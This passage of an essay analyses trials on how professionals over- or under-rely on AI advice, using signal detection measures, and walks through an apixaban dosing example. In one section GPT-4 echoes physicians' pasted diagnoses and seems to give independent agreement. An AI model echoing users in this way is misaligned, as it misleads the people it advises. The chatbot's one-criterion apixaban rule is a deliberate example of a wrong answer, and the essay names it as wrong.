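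Physicians have benefited more from AI in later trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they formed their own. Physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

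### The cost of refusing right answers

To measure underreliance, researchers need to know what a professional thought before she saw the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) by having 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answer 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw the option chosen by CORA, a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout, along with excerpts from guidelines and a textbook. She rated whether each excerpt supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed her answer.

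Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the gain may have come from having a second chance to think. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's advice was right, but not both. The last two columns show the results of the signal detection formulas, with a change of answer counted as accepting the advice.

| Physician's view of the excerpts | Corrected her answer when CORA was right | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | d' | c |
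|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None supported CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

Physicians were much more likely to change their answer when an excerpt seemed to support CORA, whether CORA was right or wrong. CORA gave only its chosen option, without an explanation, so any persuasive text came from the sources. The researchers did not control how supportive the excerpts looked, and physicians who already leaned towards CORA's answer may have been more inclined to see the excerpts as supporting it. There were also few wrong answers.

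Physicians rejected 61 right answers from CORA and gave up 17 of their own right answers when CORA was wrong. The rates were similar, at 36% and 35%. Underreliance did more damage only because CORA was usually right when it and the physicians disagreed. By these counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of all decisions, so physicians would have done better on average by always accepting its answer.

This complicates the case against persuasive wording. If physicians had responded to all of CORA's answers as they did to those with seemingly supportive excerpts, they would have corrected about 21 more of their own mistakes and given up about 14 more right answers. Accuracy would have risen by about one percentage point, even though the number of right answers they gave up would have almost doubled. Judged by average accuracy alone, this would be an improvement.

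As models become more accurate, cases where only the model is right outnumber cases where only the professional is right by even more. Let h be the chance that the professional is right without the model's help, and m the chance that the model is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that only the model is right is m(1 − h), and the chance that only the professional is right is h(1 − m). The table assumes that h is 70% and that, as in Chanda's study, professionals reject about 35% of the corrections they need and abandon about 35% of their right answers when the model's answer is wrong.

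| Model is right | Right answers refused, per 1,000 decisions | Own right answers given up, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 63 | 98 |
| 70% | 74 | 74 |
| 90% | 95 | 25 |
| 98% | 103 | 5 |

When both kinds of error are equally bad, underreliance costs more as soon as the model is more accurate than the professional. But a doctor may reasonably think it worse to abandon a correct diagnosis than to miss a chance to fix a wrong one. If it is r times as bad, underreliance costs more only when

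m / (1 − m) > r × h / (1 − h)

With r at 5 and h at 70%, the model has to be right more than 92% of the time. CORA reached 93% on a larger set of dermatology questions when it ran on GPT-5. The calculation also assumes that professionals keep rejecting the model's answers and giving up their own at the same rates. If they become less watchful as errors become rarer, they will reject fewer right answers but accept more of the wrong ones that remain.

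## Interface changes that help users tell right answers from wrong ones

Professionals who become more suspicious of AI advice will follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. A warning, display or forced delay should therefore raise users' sensitivity, so that they reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

Better average accuracy in a trial does not prove that an interface change helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, because researchers often make half of the AI's answers wrong. As the worked example in the first section showed, a reader who accepts fewer answers in such a trial can make more correct decisions even if her sensitivity is unchanged, but she would make fewer correct decisions with a model that is right nine times in ten.

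### Warnings about particular answers

After their trial of planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, Qazi and colleagues tested in another trial whether warnings would help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, plus a percentage and a traffic light for each recommendation.

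Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed recommendations, they scored about 15 points higher on those. That gain would be larger if the warnings also led physicians to reject some sound recommendations. Only separate results for flawed and sound recommendations could show whether the warnings helped physicians tell the two apart or just made them more cautious.

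The two cues probably work differently. The figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy is the same in every case, so it can change how much a physician trusts ChatGPT overall but can't help her identify which recommendation is wrong. The traffic light could help with that because it changes from case to case. The trial can't separate the two cues' effects because the same physicians saw both.

According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the traffic light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%.

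Suppose ChatGPT's general accuracy is 85%. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 40% average 70%, so the light is red. But if two models give 100% and the third detects a serious problem and gives 60%, the average is about 87% and the light is orange. Averaging can therefore hide a single low rating, even when it is correct. Using the lowest rating instead would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms.

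The light fails when all three models share an error. Suppose each model approves 20% of wrong recommendations with full confidence. If their mistakes are independent, all three will approve the same wrong recommendation only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose each model still approves 20%, but one wrong recommendation in ten reflects an error common to all three models, and their other mistakes are independent. All three would then approve about 10% of wrong recommendations. The physician would see a green light on those and have more reason to trust the error than if she had seen no light.

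Shared errors are a particular concern here because GPT-5.1 rates advice that came from GPT-5.1. In the trial, the researchers inserted the errors, so the model was judging mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, it would be judging its own mistakes and would probably miss more of them.

### Displays of evidence

An interface can show how much outside evidence supports an answer instead of rating the answer itself. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display with 81 people recruited online. Each participant read three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and rated how factual each was from 0 to 10. Some summaries were true. The researchers invented others, with details such as a fictional "Hua Dynasty", and matched them to the true ones in length, tone and style.

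One summary had no signal, one had a "Made with AI" label, and one had a sidebar showing how many of its claims the system had verified and from which sources. The table gives the average ratings.

| What participants saw | Fabricated text | True text | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" label | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
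| Evidence display | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

The last column roughly corresponds to sensitivity. An intervention should widen the gap between the two ratings without making participants more suspicious in general. The display did this, widening the gap while the midpoint between the ratings stayed at about 6.0.

However, the researchers made the display correct every time. True summaries appeared with a high score and fabricated ones with none, so participants could get the answer from the sidebar without judging the text. The experiment shows that people use a reliable signal when they have one, but it didn't test what they do when the signal is wrong.

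The comparison without a signal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers did not show every topic in every condition. Without a signal, the fabricated texts were about silk or matcha and the true one was about quantum computing. With the label, the fabricated text was about quantum computing and the true one was about silk or matcha. Suppose the label had no effect, and participants found the quantum text about 1.1 points less believable than the others, whether or not it was true. If true texts were otherwise about 0.6 points more believable than fabricated ones, the measured gap would be −0.5 without a signal and 1.7 with the label, almost exactly what Zhang and colleagues found. So their data don't show that readers couldn't tell true text from fluent fabrication, or that the label helped them. The same topic difference would have made the gap with the display smaller,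 so it can't explain that result.

Zhang and colleagues also built a working version of the score. A language model splits the answer into separate claims, and a search engine looks up each one. The system gives each of the top three results credit for its website's reputation, with government sites, universities and Wikipedia at the top and Reddit near the bottom. It gives more credit to pages that contain more of the claim's capitalized words, and a page with half of them gets an eighth of the full amount. The system adds up the credit and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. It also has the model answer the question five times and compares the answers in pairs. If three of the ten pairs contradict each other, it multiplies the score by 0.7.

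This method has two weaknesses that matter for specialists. First, a page can share words with a claim without agreeing with it. A page that correctly gives the two-out-of-three rule for apixaban could count as support for the chatbot's false version, because both mention the same names. Second, the system adds up support instead of averaging it, so a longer answer can score higher despite containing an error. An answer with nine claims that each have one perfect source, plus a false claim with none, scores about 0.95, while an answer with three true claims that each have one perfect source scores 0.54.

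In a test on 200 answers from a small model, of which another model judged 41 wrong, the score barely detected errors. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one was 0.535, where 0.5 is guessing. The searches alone did slightly worse than guessing (0.47), partly because popular misconceptions have plenty of support online. Comparing the five answers worked better (0.60). It did best on recent events, but only three of those answers were wrong. The comparison also can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time, which is the same problem as when three models share an error.

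If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, 0.535 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.12. A specialist whose own sensitivity is 1.5 would gain almost nothing from such a signal. If her errors and the signal's are independent, the best possible combination of the two has a sensitivity of

√(1.5² + 0.12²) ≈ 1.505

If she trusted the display over her own judgment, her figure would fall from 1.5 to 0.12. Zhang and colleagues excluded people with expert knowledge of the topics, so the experiment doesn't show how specialists would weigh a display against what they know. The working version also takes 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is slow for a conversation.

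### Labels and disclaimers

A label on all AI text, or a disclaimer under every answer, is less helpful in principle because it is the same for true and false claims, so it can't indicate which to believe. It could still help users tell them apart indirectly, by prompting them to read more carefully or use what they know.

Most of the evidence suggests that AI labels and warnings don't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Altay and Gilardi in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate even when they were true or a person had written them. They also cite work by Spearing and colleagues in which warnings that AI can be wrong lowered people's trust in the system but not their reliance on particular misleading articles. Professionals may likewise agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe the particular answer they are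 reading.

*Visible sources and invisible risks*, by Lin and Zhang, reports that labelling posts as AI-generated made readers' judgment worse. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people in China eight short posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were accurate and half repeated known rumours. Some carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones.

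Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more credible, but also as cold, which makes careful explanations less credible. A simpler possible explanation is that the red notice distracted some participants, so their ratings drifted towards the middle of the scale. Because the researchers had chosen accurate posts that people already found credible and false ones that people already doubted, this drift would lower the ratings of the accurate posts and raise those of the false ones. Under either explanation, the notice made participants worse at telling accurate posts from false ones, at least for these eight posts.

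Other labels and disclaimers had little effect. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. Most participants believed the label, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. In a German experiment, 508 adults read a chatbot's advice about sunscreen, and some first saw a warning that its data sources were unknown and possibly poor. The warning did not significantly change how credible they found the advice. More than half of participants failed a check on whether they remembered what they had been told about the sources, but excluding these participants did not change the result. All the advice was correct, so the experiment could only have detected a general loss of trust, not whether the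 warning helped people spot errors.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports the best result for a disclaimer. The study included about 400 online workers and tested three changes to GPT-4o's advice. Participants answered a logic question from the US law school admission test, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

One group saw a reminder to verify the information because the model might lack information about their situation. For another, words to which the model had assigned a lower probability appeared in red or pink. A third group saw an argument for the answer but not the answer itself, and had to work out which option the argument supported. The table covers cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns show the results of applying the signal detection formulas to the published rates.

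| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting mainly made people accept less of the advice. It cut reliance on right advice almost as much as reliance on wrong advice, and only slightly improved people's ability to tell the two apart. A word's probability is also a poor guide to truth, since a model may assign a word low probability only because a synonym would fit equally well, or assign high probability to a false number. Participants who saw the highlighting gained more confidence when they relied on the advice wrongly than when they relied on it appropriately.

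The disclaimer raised sensitivity without making participants much more cautious. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, and the result may partly be due to chance. The study's measure of success was the share of right advice followed divided by the share of wrong advice followed, and the disclaimer's effect on this ratio was only just statistically significant. The ratio can also rise when people only become more cautious. If the reader in the first section's worked example went from accepting 95% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones to accepting 75% and 20%, the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 3.75, although her sensitivity would stay the same. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the accuracy of participants' final answers.

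The gain did not clearly carry over to a second task, in which participants estimated quantities. If we count people as following the advice when they moved more than halfway towards it, sensitivity was 0.56 with ordinary advice and 0.57 with the disclaimer. The disclaimer had a small advantage under stricter and looser definitions, but it did not significantly improve results on the study's own measure. People may also learn to ignore a disclaimer they see hundreds of times, and no participant used the system long enough to test this.

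### Making people think first

Another approach is to interrupt users before they can accept an answer, for example by making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Zana Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They called such interruptions cognitive forcing functions and found that these reduced overreliance more than explanations did. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the most effective interruptions were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

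That evidence covers only overreliance, which is half of the test. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, leaving out the answer was a forcing function of this kind, and it doubled sensitivity on the logic questions. On the estimation task, the researchers removed the last step of the calculation so that participants had to do it themselves. Many seem to have ignored the advice instead. If moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it, participants followed 45% of both the good and the bad advice, a sensitivity of zero. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got it in the ordinary form. Extra time does not help if people spend it doing arithmetic instead of checking whether the method is sound.

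The comparison also understates what forcing might do, because every participant, including those given ordinary advice, had to answer alone before seeing the advice. That requirement is itself a forcing function, and chatbot users don't usually face it.

Forcing functions can fail for professional decisions too. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. They were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people may need the most help, since Ibrahim and colleagues report that they are more likely to overrely on AI.

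*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem. This may explain why forcing people to look harder has mixed results. An interruption gives a professional a reason to check but doesn't make checking easier. A pharmacist made to pause for ten seconds over the apixaban answer still has to find the drug label. A link to the exact sentence on the label might help her more.

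Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors should answer before seeing the AI's analysis. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an analysis from a specially instructed version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the system then compared the two analyses and criticized each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points).

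Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help physicians with the decisions that matter most to patients, the final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on these decisions than those who answered first. Those who answered first often revised their answers after seeing the advice, and their scores on these decisions then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The advice contained no planted errors, and GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so following it was usually a good strategy. A trial with more wrong advice might favour answering first.

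The AI's analysis was also meant to be independent, but physicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the chat, and the AI then tended to repeat them. This flaw could undermine any similar design. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but 3% of the time when the AI had. A physician with the wrong diagnosis could therefore receive what looks like independent agreement. A better system would have the model finish its analysis before it receives the physician's, then compare the two.

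### Letting a machine do the checking

Users can check some claims with a proof assistant instead of judging the answer by reading it. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The proof has to be in a formal language, such as Lean, that leaves no room for vague steps. The program rejects any step that doesn't follow, however convincing the explanation around it sounds.

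Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Programmers face a similar problem when AI writes code faster than they can review it. They can use a proof assistant to show that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. But *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) notes that companies rarely do this because writing the proofs by hand is so expensive.

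Recent language models can speed up this work. Yao evaluates how well they turn a specification into Lean code and a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. Trying to write such a proof can also expose bugs, because nobody can prove that a faulty program meets its specification.

Judged by the same test as the other interventions, a proof assistant does extremely well at checking whether a proof is valid. It should accept almost no invalid proofs, so a user can rely on the result without trusting the model that wrote the proof. She may still miss some right answers, because a program can be correct even if nobody has found a proof. In that case she has to read or test the code.

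The user still has to judge whether the proved statement is the one that matters. Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as it runs only one thread at a time. That is much stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some inputs. But it doesn't cover larger inputs or several threads, and it doesn't show that the program computes the right result. Someone who reads only that the program is "formally verified" could easily assume the proof covers all three.

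People can save effort by writing general specifications. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a method in which people define once how to produce the specification for each task of a given kind, and machines check every solution. When used to translate material from one proof language to another, the method was 350 times as fast as manual verification. As the number of tasks grows, the human work stays about the same, but a mistake in the shared definition could affect every task.

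AI can also write the specifications. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that studies a codebase, decides what to prove and proves it with almost no human help. On three real codebases, it produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Someone still has to decide whether those theorems cover the ways the autopilot could fail. If they rely on the model's plain-English summary, they are again judging fluent text that the proof assistant hasn't checked against the theorems.

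The apixaban rule shows how a perfect proof can support a wrong decision. Let A, W and C each be 1 if the patient meets the criterion for age, weight or creatinine, and 0 if not. A pharmacy program should recommend the reduced dose exactly when

A + W + C ≥ 2

If a chatbot wrote the specification with a 1 in place of the 2, a program that followed it would still pass a proof assistant's check, but would give the wrong dose to every patient who met exactly one criterion. A pharmacist could find the mistake by comparing one short line with the drug label, which is far easier than reading the whole program. A proof assistant can't determine which number is right, because that depends on evidence about patients.

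## Training and working habits that restore scrutiny

A pharmacist can check a one-line dosing rule against the drug label in a minute or two, but she has to think of doing it. "Training" can mean teaching people how AI works, warning them that it makes mistakes, or having them practise a way of checking answers. The distinction is useful because a person can learn a lot about AI without checking more of its answers.

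### Knowing how AI works

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI trust it more. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science, for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* Students who said they understood how language models work rated their trust in ChatGPT 3.06 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 for the rest. But Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* and found that those who reported more expertise in AI tended to trust it more.

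The conflict shrinks once we separate different kinds of knowledge. Gaba's interviewees who reported knowing more about biases in language models trusted ChatGPT less. In Edinburgh, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week trusted it more than the others (3.43 against 2.85). Someone who "knows about AI" often has both an understanding of a model's weaknesses, which seems to go with lower trust, and regular experience using it, which seems to go with higher trust. Both samples are small, and people who trust a chatbot will also use it more, so neither study shows that learning about AI changes anyone's trust.

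Neither study measured whether participants trusted right answers more than wrong ones. Feeling competent with AI may even make people less alert. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people overestimated how well they had done with ChatGPT's help, and those who knew more about AI overestimated the most.

To find out what training does, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Qazi's first trial could not show whether its 20-hour AI course helped, because every physician had taken it. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* reported that general practitioners and internists scored higher when they used AI after a course, but it also could not separate the effect of the course from that of the AI.

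Two small trials assigned the training at random. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) had 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school solve eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. All the pupils first read a short introduction to ChatGPT. Nineteen of them also read about how it works, where it fails and how to use it well, which took about three and a half minutes longer.

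In *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues (2025) gave nine dental students an hour of training on an AI system and nine others only a five-minute video. The training covered how the system worked, its accuracy and its limits, and included practice with X-rays. The students then judged from X-rays whether removing deep decay would expose the soft tissue inside a tooth, with the system's prediction in front of them.

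The table shows how often each group agreed with the AI. The dental figures are calculated from the published averages, assuming the system was right in 78% of cases, its accuracy in an earlier test. They are rough, so the last two columns are rounded to one decimal place.

| Group | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, introduction only | 81% | 56% | 0.7 | −0.5 |
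| Pupils, full text | 63% | 49% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Dental students, video only | 78% | 68% | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Dental students, one hour of training | 83% | 82% | 0.1 | −0.9 |

The full text made pupils reject more of ChatGPT's right answers. They also accepted fewer wrong ones, but that drop was small enough to be chance. The dental training made students more likely to agree with the AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. The content of the training may explain why the results differed, since the pupils read about ChatGPT's failures, while the dental students heard how the system compared with experienced dentists, two of whom had scored below it. Sensitivity looks lower after training in both trials, but with so few participants the safest reading is that neither showed any sign of improvement.

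The Estonian pupils who read the full text didn't spend longer on the puzzles. Across both groups, pupils who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong suggestions rejected more of them, but the same was true of its right suggestions.

Earlier experiments with simulated AI systems had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one by Chiang and Yin, in which a short text reduced overreliance by explaining that an AI performs worse on cases unlike those it has seen before. Readers learn from this when to be suspicious, which could help them pick out bad advice. Puppart and Aru also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both overreliance and underreliance.

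### Warnings

Making people suspicious of AI is fairly easy. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,223 US adults in total, that did so with a passage of 174 words in one and 301 in the other. The passage explained that AI can repeat human biases and invent facts. Participants then read a misleading article in which ChatGPT defended trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. In the second experiment, the article cited invented experts and statistics.

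The warning lowered participants' general trust in AI-generated information both times, but it did not significantly reduce their agreement with the article's conclusions. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes and users should check important information, changed neither their trust nor their agreement.

A specific correction worked better. In the second experiment, some participants read the article and then a 77-word correction, which said that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and listed the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence. When participants received both the warning and the correction, their views did not differ significantly from those of people who had never read the misleading claims.

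In the second experiment, the warning alone reduced the article's influence by about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the correction, and the difference between the two could easily be chance. The first experiment gave moderate evidence that a warning had no effect, but its warning was shorter.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants became suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. If so, a warning might help a specialist reading about her own field but do little for her one subfield away. The experiments didn't test this. They also didn't include a sound article arguing a similar case, so they can't show whether the warning would also make people reject good arguments. *Echoes of Doubt* cites earlier work in which warnings about misinformation led people to mistake true information for false.

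### Judging a claim at first reading

An easier habit is to decide whether a claim is true as soon as you read it. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), 527 people first simply read 60 claims about products with made-up brand names. When they later rated these claims alongside new ones, they rated the familiar claims as truer. In a second experiment, participants judged whether each claim was true when they first saw it, and later rated the familiar claims as no truer than the new ones.

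Turning a claim into a question has a similar but weaker effect. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, presented obscure claims to people either as statements ("The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia") or as questions. In an experiment with 100 people, repetition raised belief by 0.87 standard deviations for statements and by 0.24 for questions, and the increase for questions was too small to rule out chance. In two larger experiments, with 325 and 235 people, questions greatly reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it. In one of these, seeing the claim as a question the first time was enough to reduce the effect, even if people later judged it as a statement.

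Each habit takes a few seconds per claim, but the experiments measured only how much more people believe a claim when they see it again, not the full effect of reading a chatbot's answer. A pharmacist who judges the false apixaban rule on Monday may be less likely to find it more convincing when another answer repeats it on Thursday. But if its smooth wording had already persuaded her on Monday, neither habit would necessarily help, because preventing the effect of repetition doesn't make anyone better at spotting errors.

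It is also unclear how much the reader needs to know beforehand. According to Mattavelli and colleagues, focusing on accuracy worked in Brashier's study only when people already knew the relevant facts. Bell's participants could not have known anything about the invented brands, yet the effect still disappeared. They may have remembered their first ratings and repeated them. In Bell's first experiment, only about a minute of arithmetic separated the two phases. If the second experiment had a similar gap, the protection might not last for days.

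### Asking, explaining and using a list

In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, answering a question about an explanation or writing their own halved the appeal of empty jargon for lay readers. Answering the question took them at least 30 seconds. Nobody has shown that specialists benefit as much.

Practice in asking questions can change how people use a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared how middle-school students with and without a short workshop used a language model on science problems. Workshop students were less likely to accept vague prompts, and they asked more follow-up questions when a prompt was too vague to produce a good answer. Their judgments of the answers also depended more on how precise the prompt was. This is more promising than the Estonian result, because the students were skeptical mainly where skepticism was justified. But they did only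 modestly better on the final task, and both groups scored poorly. How much students said they knew about AI did not predict how they behaved.

A list of typical errors can help readers notice things they would otherwise overlook. For example, a 34-question list led NASA scientists to notice false citations. But at ten seconds a question, a list that long adds nearly six minutes to checking each answer. Professionals would need a much shorter list, focused on errors that they tend to miss and that would change their decisions.

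Another approach is to teach people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why an earlier attempt at this had not made people's answers more accurate. One reason may be that accuracy doesn't capture everything people learn, since someone can correctly expect the model to fail on a question and still be unable to answer it herself. The paper therefore also measures how well people predict whether the model will succeed. This is arguably the more useful skill for a pharmacist, who can check a reference book when she expects the model to be wrong.

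### Checking outside the chat

Some of the people Gaba and colleagues interviewed checked ChatGPT's claims with a search engine, while others relied on intuition. One interviewee sometimes recognized an error because "that was a weird way to say it", but this method works poorly with fluent models.

Checking a model's claims can also teach people how far to trust it. A postgraduate told Bouyzourn and Birch that he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, then started looking up its references and found that some did not exist. After that he stopped trusting it for more complex work.

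Checking a chatbot's answer has to involve evidence the chatbot did not choose. When the consultants challenged GPT-4, it gave them more arguments for its recommendation. Sources shown next to an answer are better, but an excerpt can also seem to support a wrong answer, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues. A reader who opens the full guideline can see the text around the excerpt, including any exceptions.

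Relying on an AI to check claims may later make people worse at checking them on their own. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged misinformation much more accurately while a chatbot was helping them, but their accuracy on items they judged without it fell steadily over four weeks. The researchers attribute at least part of the decline to dependence on the chatbot or to tiredness within each session. A professional who always asks a second model whether the first is right could similarly lose practice at finding errors herself.

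### Forming a view before asking

Writing down an answer before consulting the AI takes little extra time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI's analysis first. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. Answering first did not improve their scores, as described in the previous section.

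Committing to an answer first also doesn't stop people from following bad advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students.

A written first answer does provide a record of how the AI changed someone's mind. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

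The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose accuracy had worsened or improved reported more influence than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. They could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers lead a discussion after such exercises to show students which changes were mistakes.

Every student had both the lecture and the practice, so the exercise does not show that either one protected anyone. Students who started with the lowest accuracy gained the most, but some of that gain would be expected without help, since people who do unusually badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next.

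### The routine applied to one answer

Suppose the pharmacist's patient has atrial fibrillation, is 82 years old, weighs 71 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL. Before she opens the chatbot, she takes about 20 seconds to write, "5 mg twice a day. I think age alone isn't enough. 70% sure."

She then asks the chatbot without including her own answer, because the AI in Everett's trial tended to repeat what physicians had pasted in. The chatbot's answer is 2.5 mg, with the explanation that the patient is over 80 and any one of the three characteristics is enough.

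The pharmacist looks for the claim that decides this case rather than checking every sentence. The patient weighs 11 kg more than the limit and her creatinine is well below its limit, so a small error in either number would make no difference. The recommendation depends on the rule that one characteristic is enough, so the pharmacist asks whether a patient needs one or two.

She opens the dosing section of the US label and finds that it requires at least two. She also checks that the sentence is about atrial fibrillation, because the label has different instructions for treating blood clots. These checks take two minutes. Finally, she writes the reason in her own words: "Meets age only, so 5 mg." The whole routine takes about three minutes.

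Because she had answered first, she knew that something needed checking, although her answer did not correct the chatbot. A hypothetical set of 100 questions, each with two possible answers, can illustrate how useful that is. She is right on 70 before asking, the model is right on 90, and their errors are independent.

| | Number of questions | Model is wrong | Chance that the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
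| She and the model agree | 66 | 3 | 4.5% |
| She and the model disagree | 34 | 7 | 21% |

If she looked up only the disagreements, she would catch seven of the model's ten errors. At 20 seconds for each first answer and two minutes for each lookup, this would take about 100 minutes, half as long as looking up everything.

She can skip the rest only when the stakes are low. By the rule in the first section, a 4.5% chance of error is acceptable for a minor detail in a talk to students but far too high for a drug dose. For a dose, she should open the label even when the chatbot confirms what she thought.

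Agreement is also weaker evidence if she and the model share misconceptions. If both were wrong on six of the 100 questions instead of three, but each was still right as often as before, the chance of error when they agreed would rise to about 8%, and looking up the disagreements would catch only four of the ten errors.
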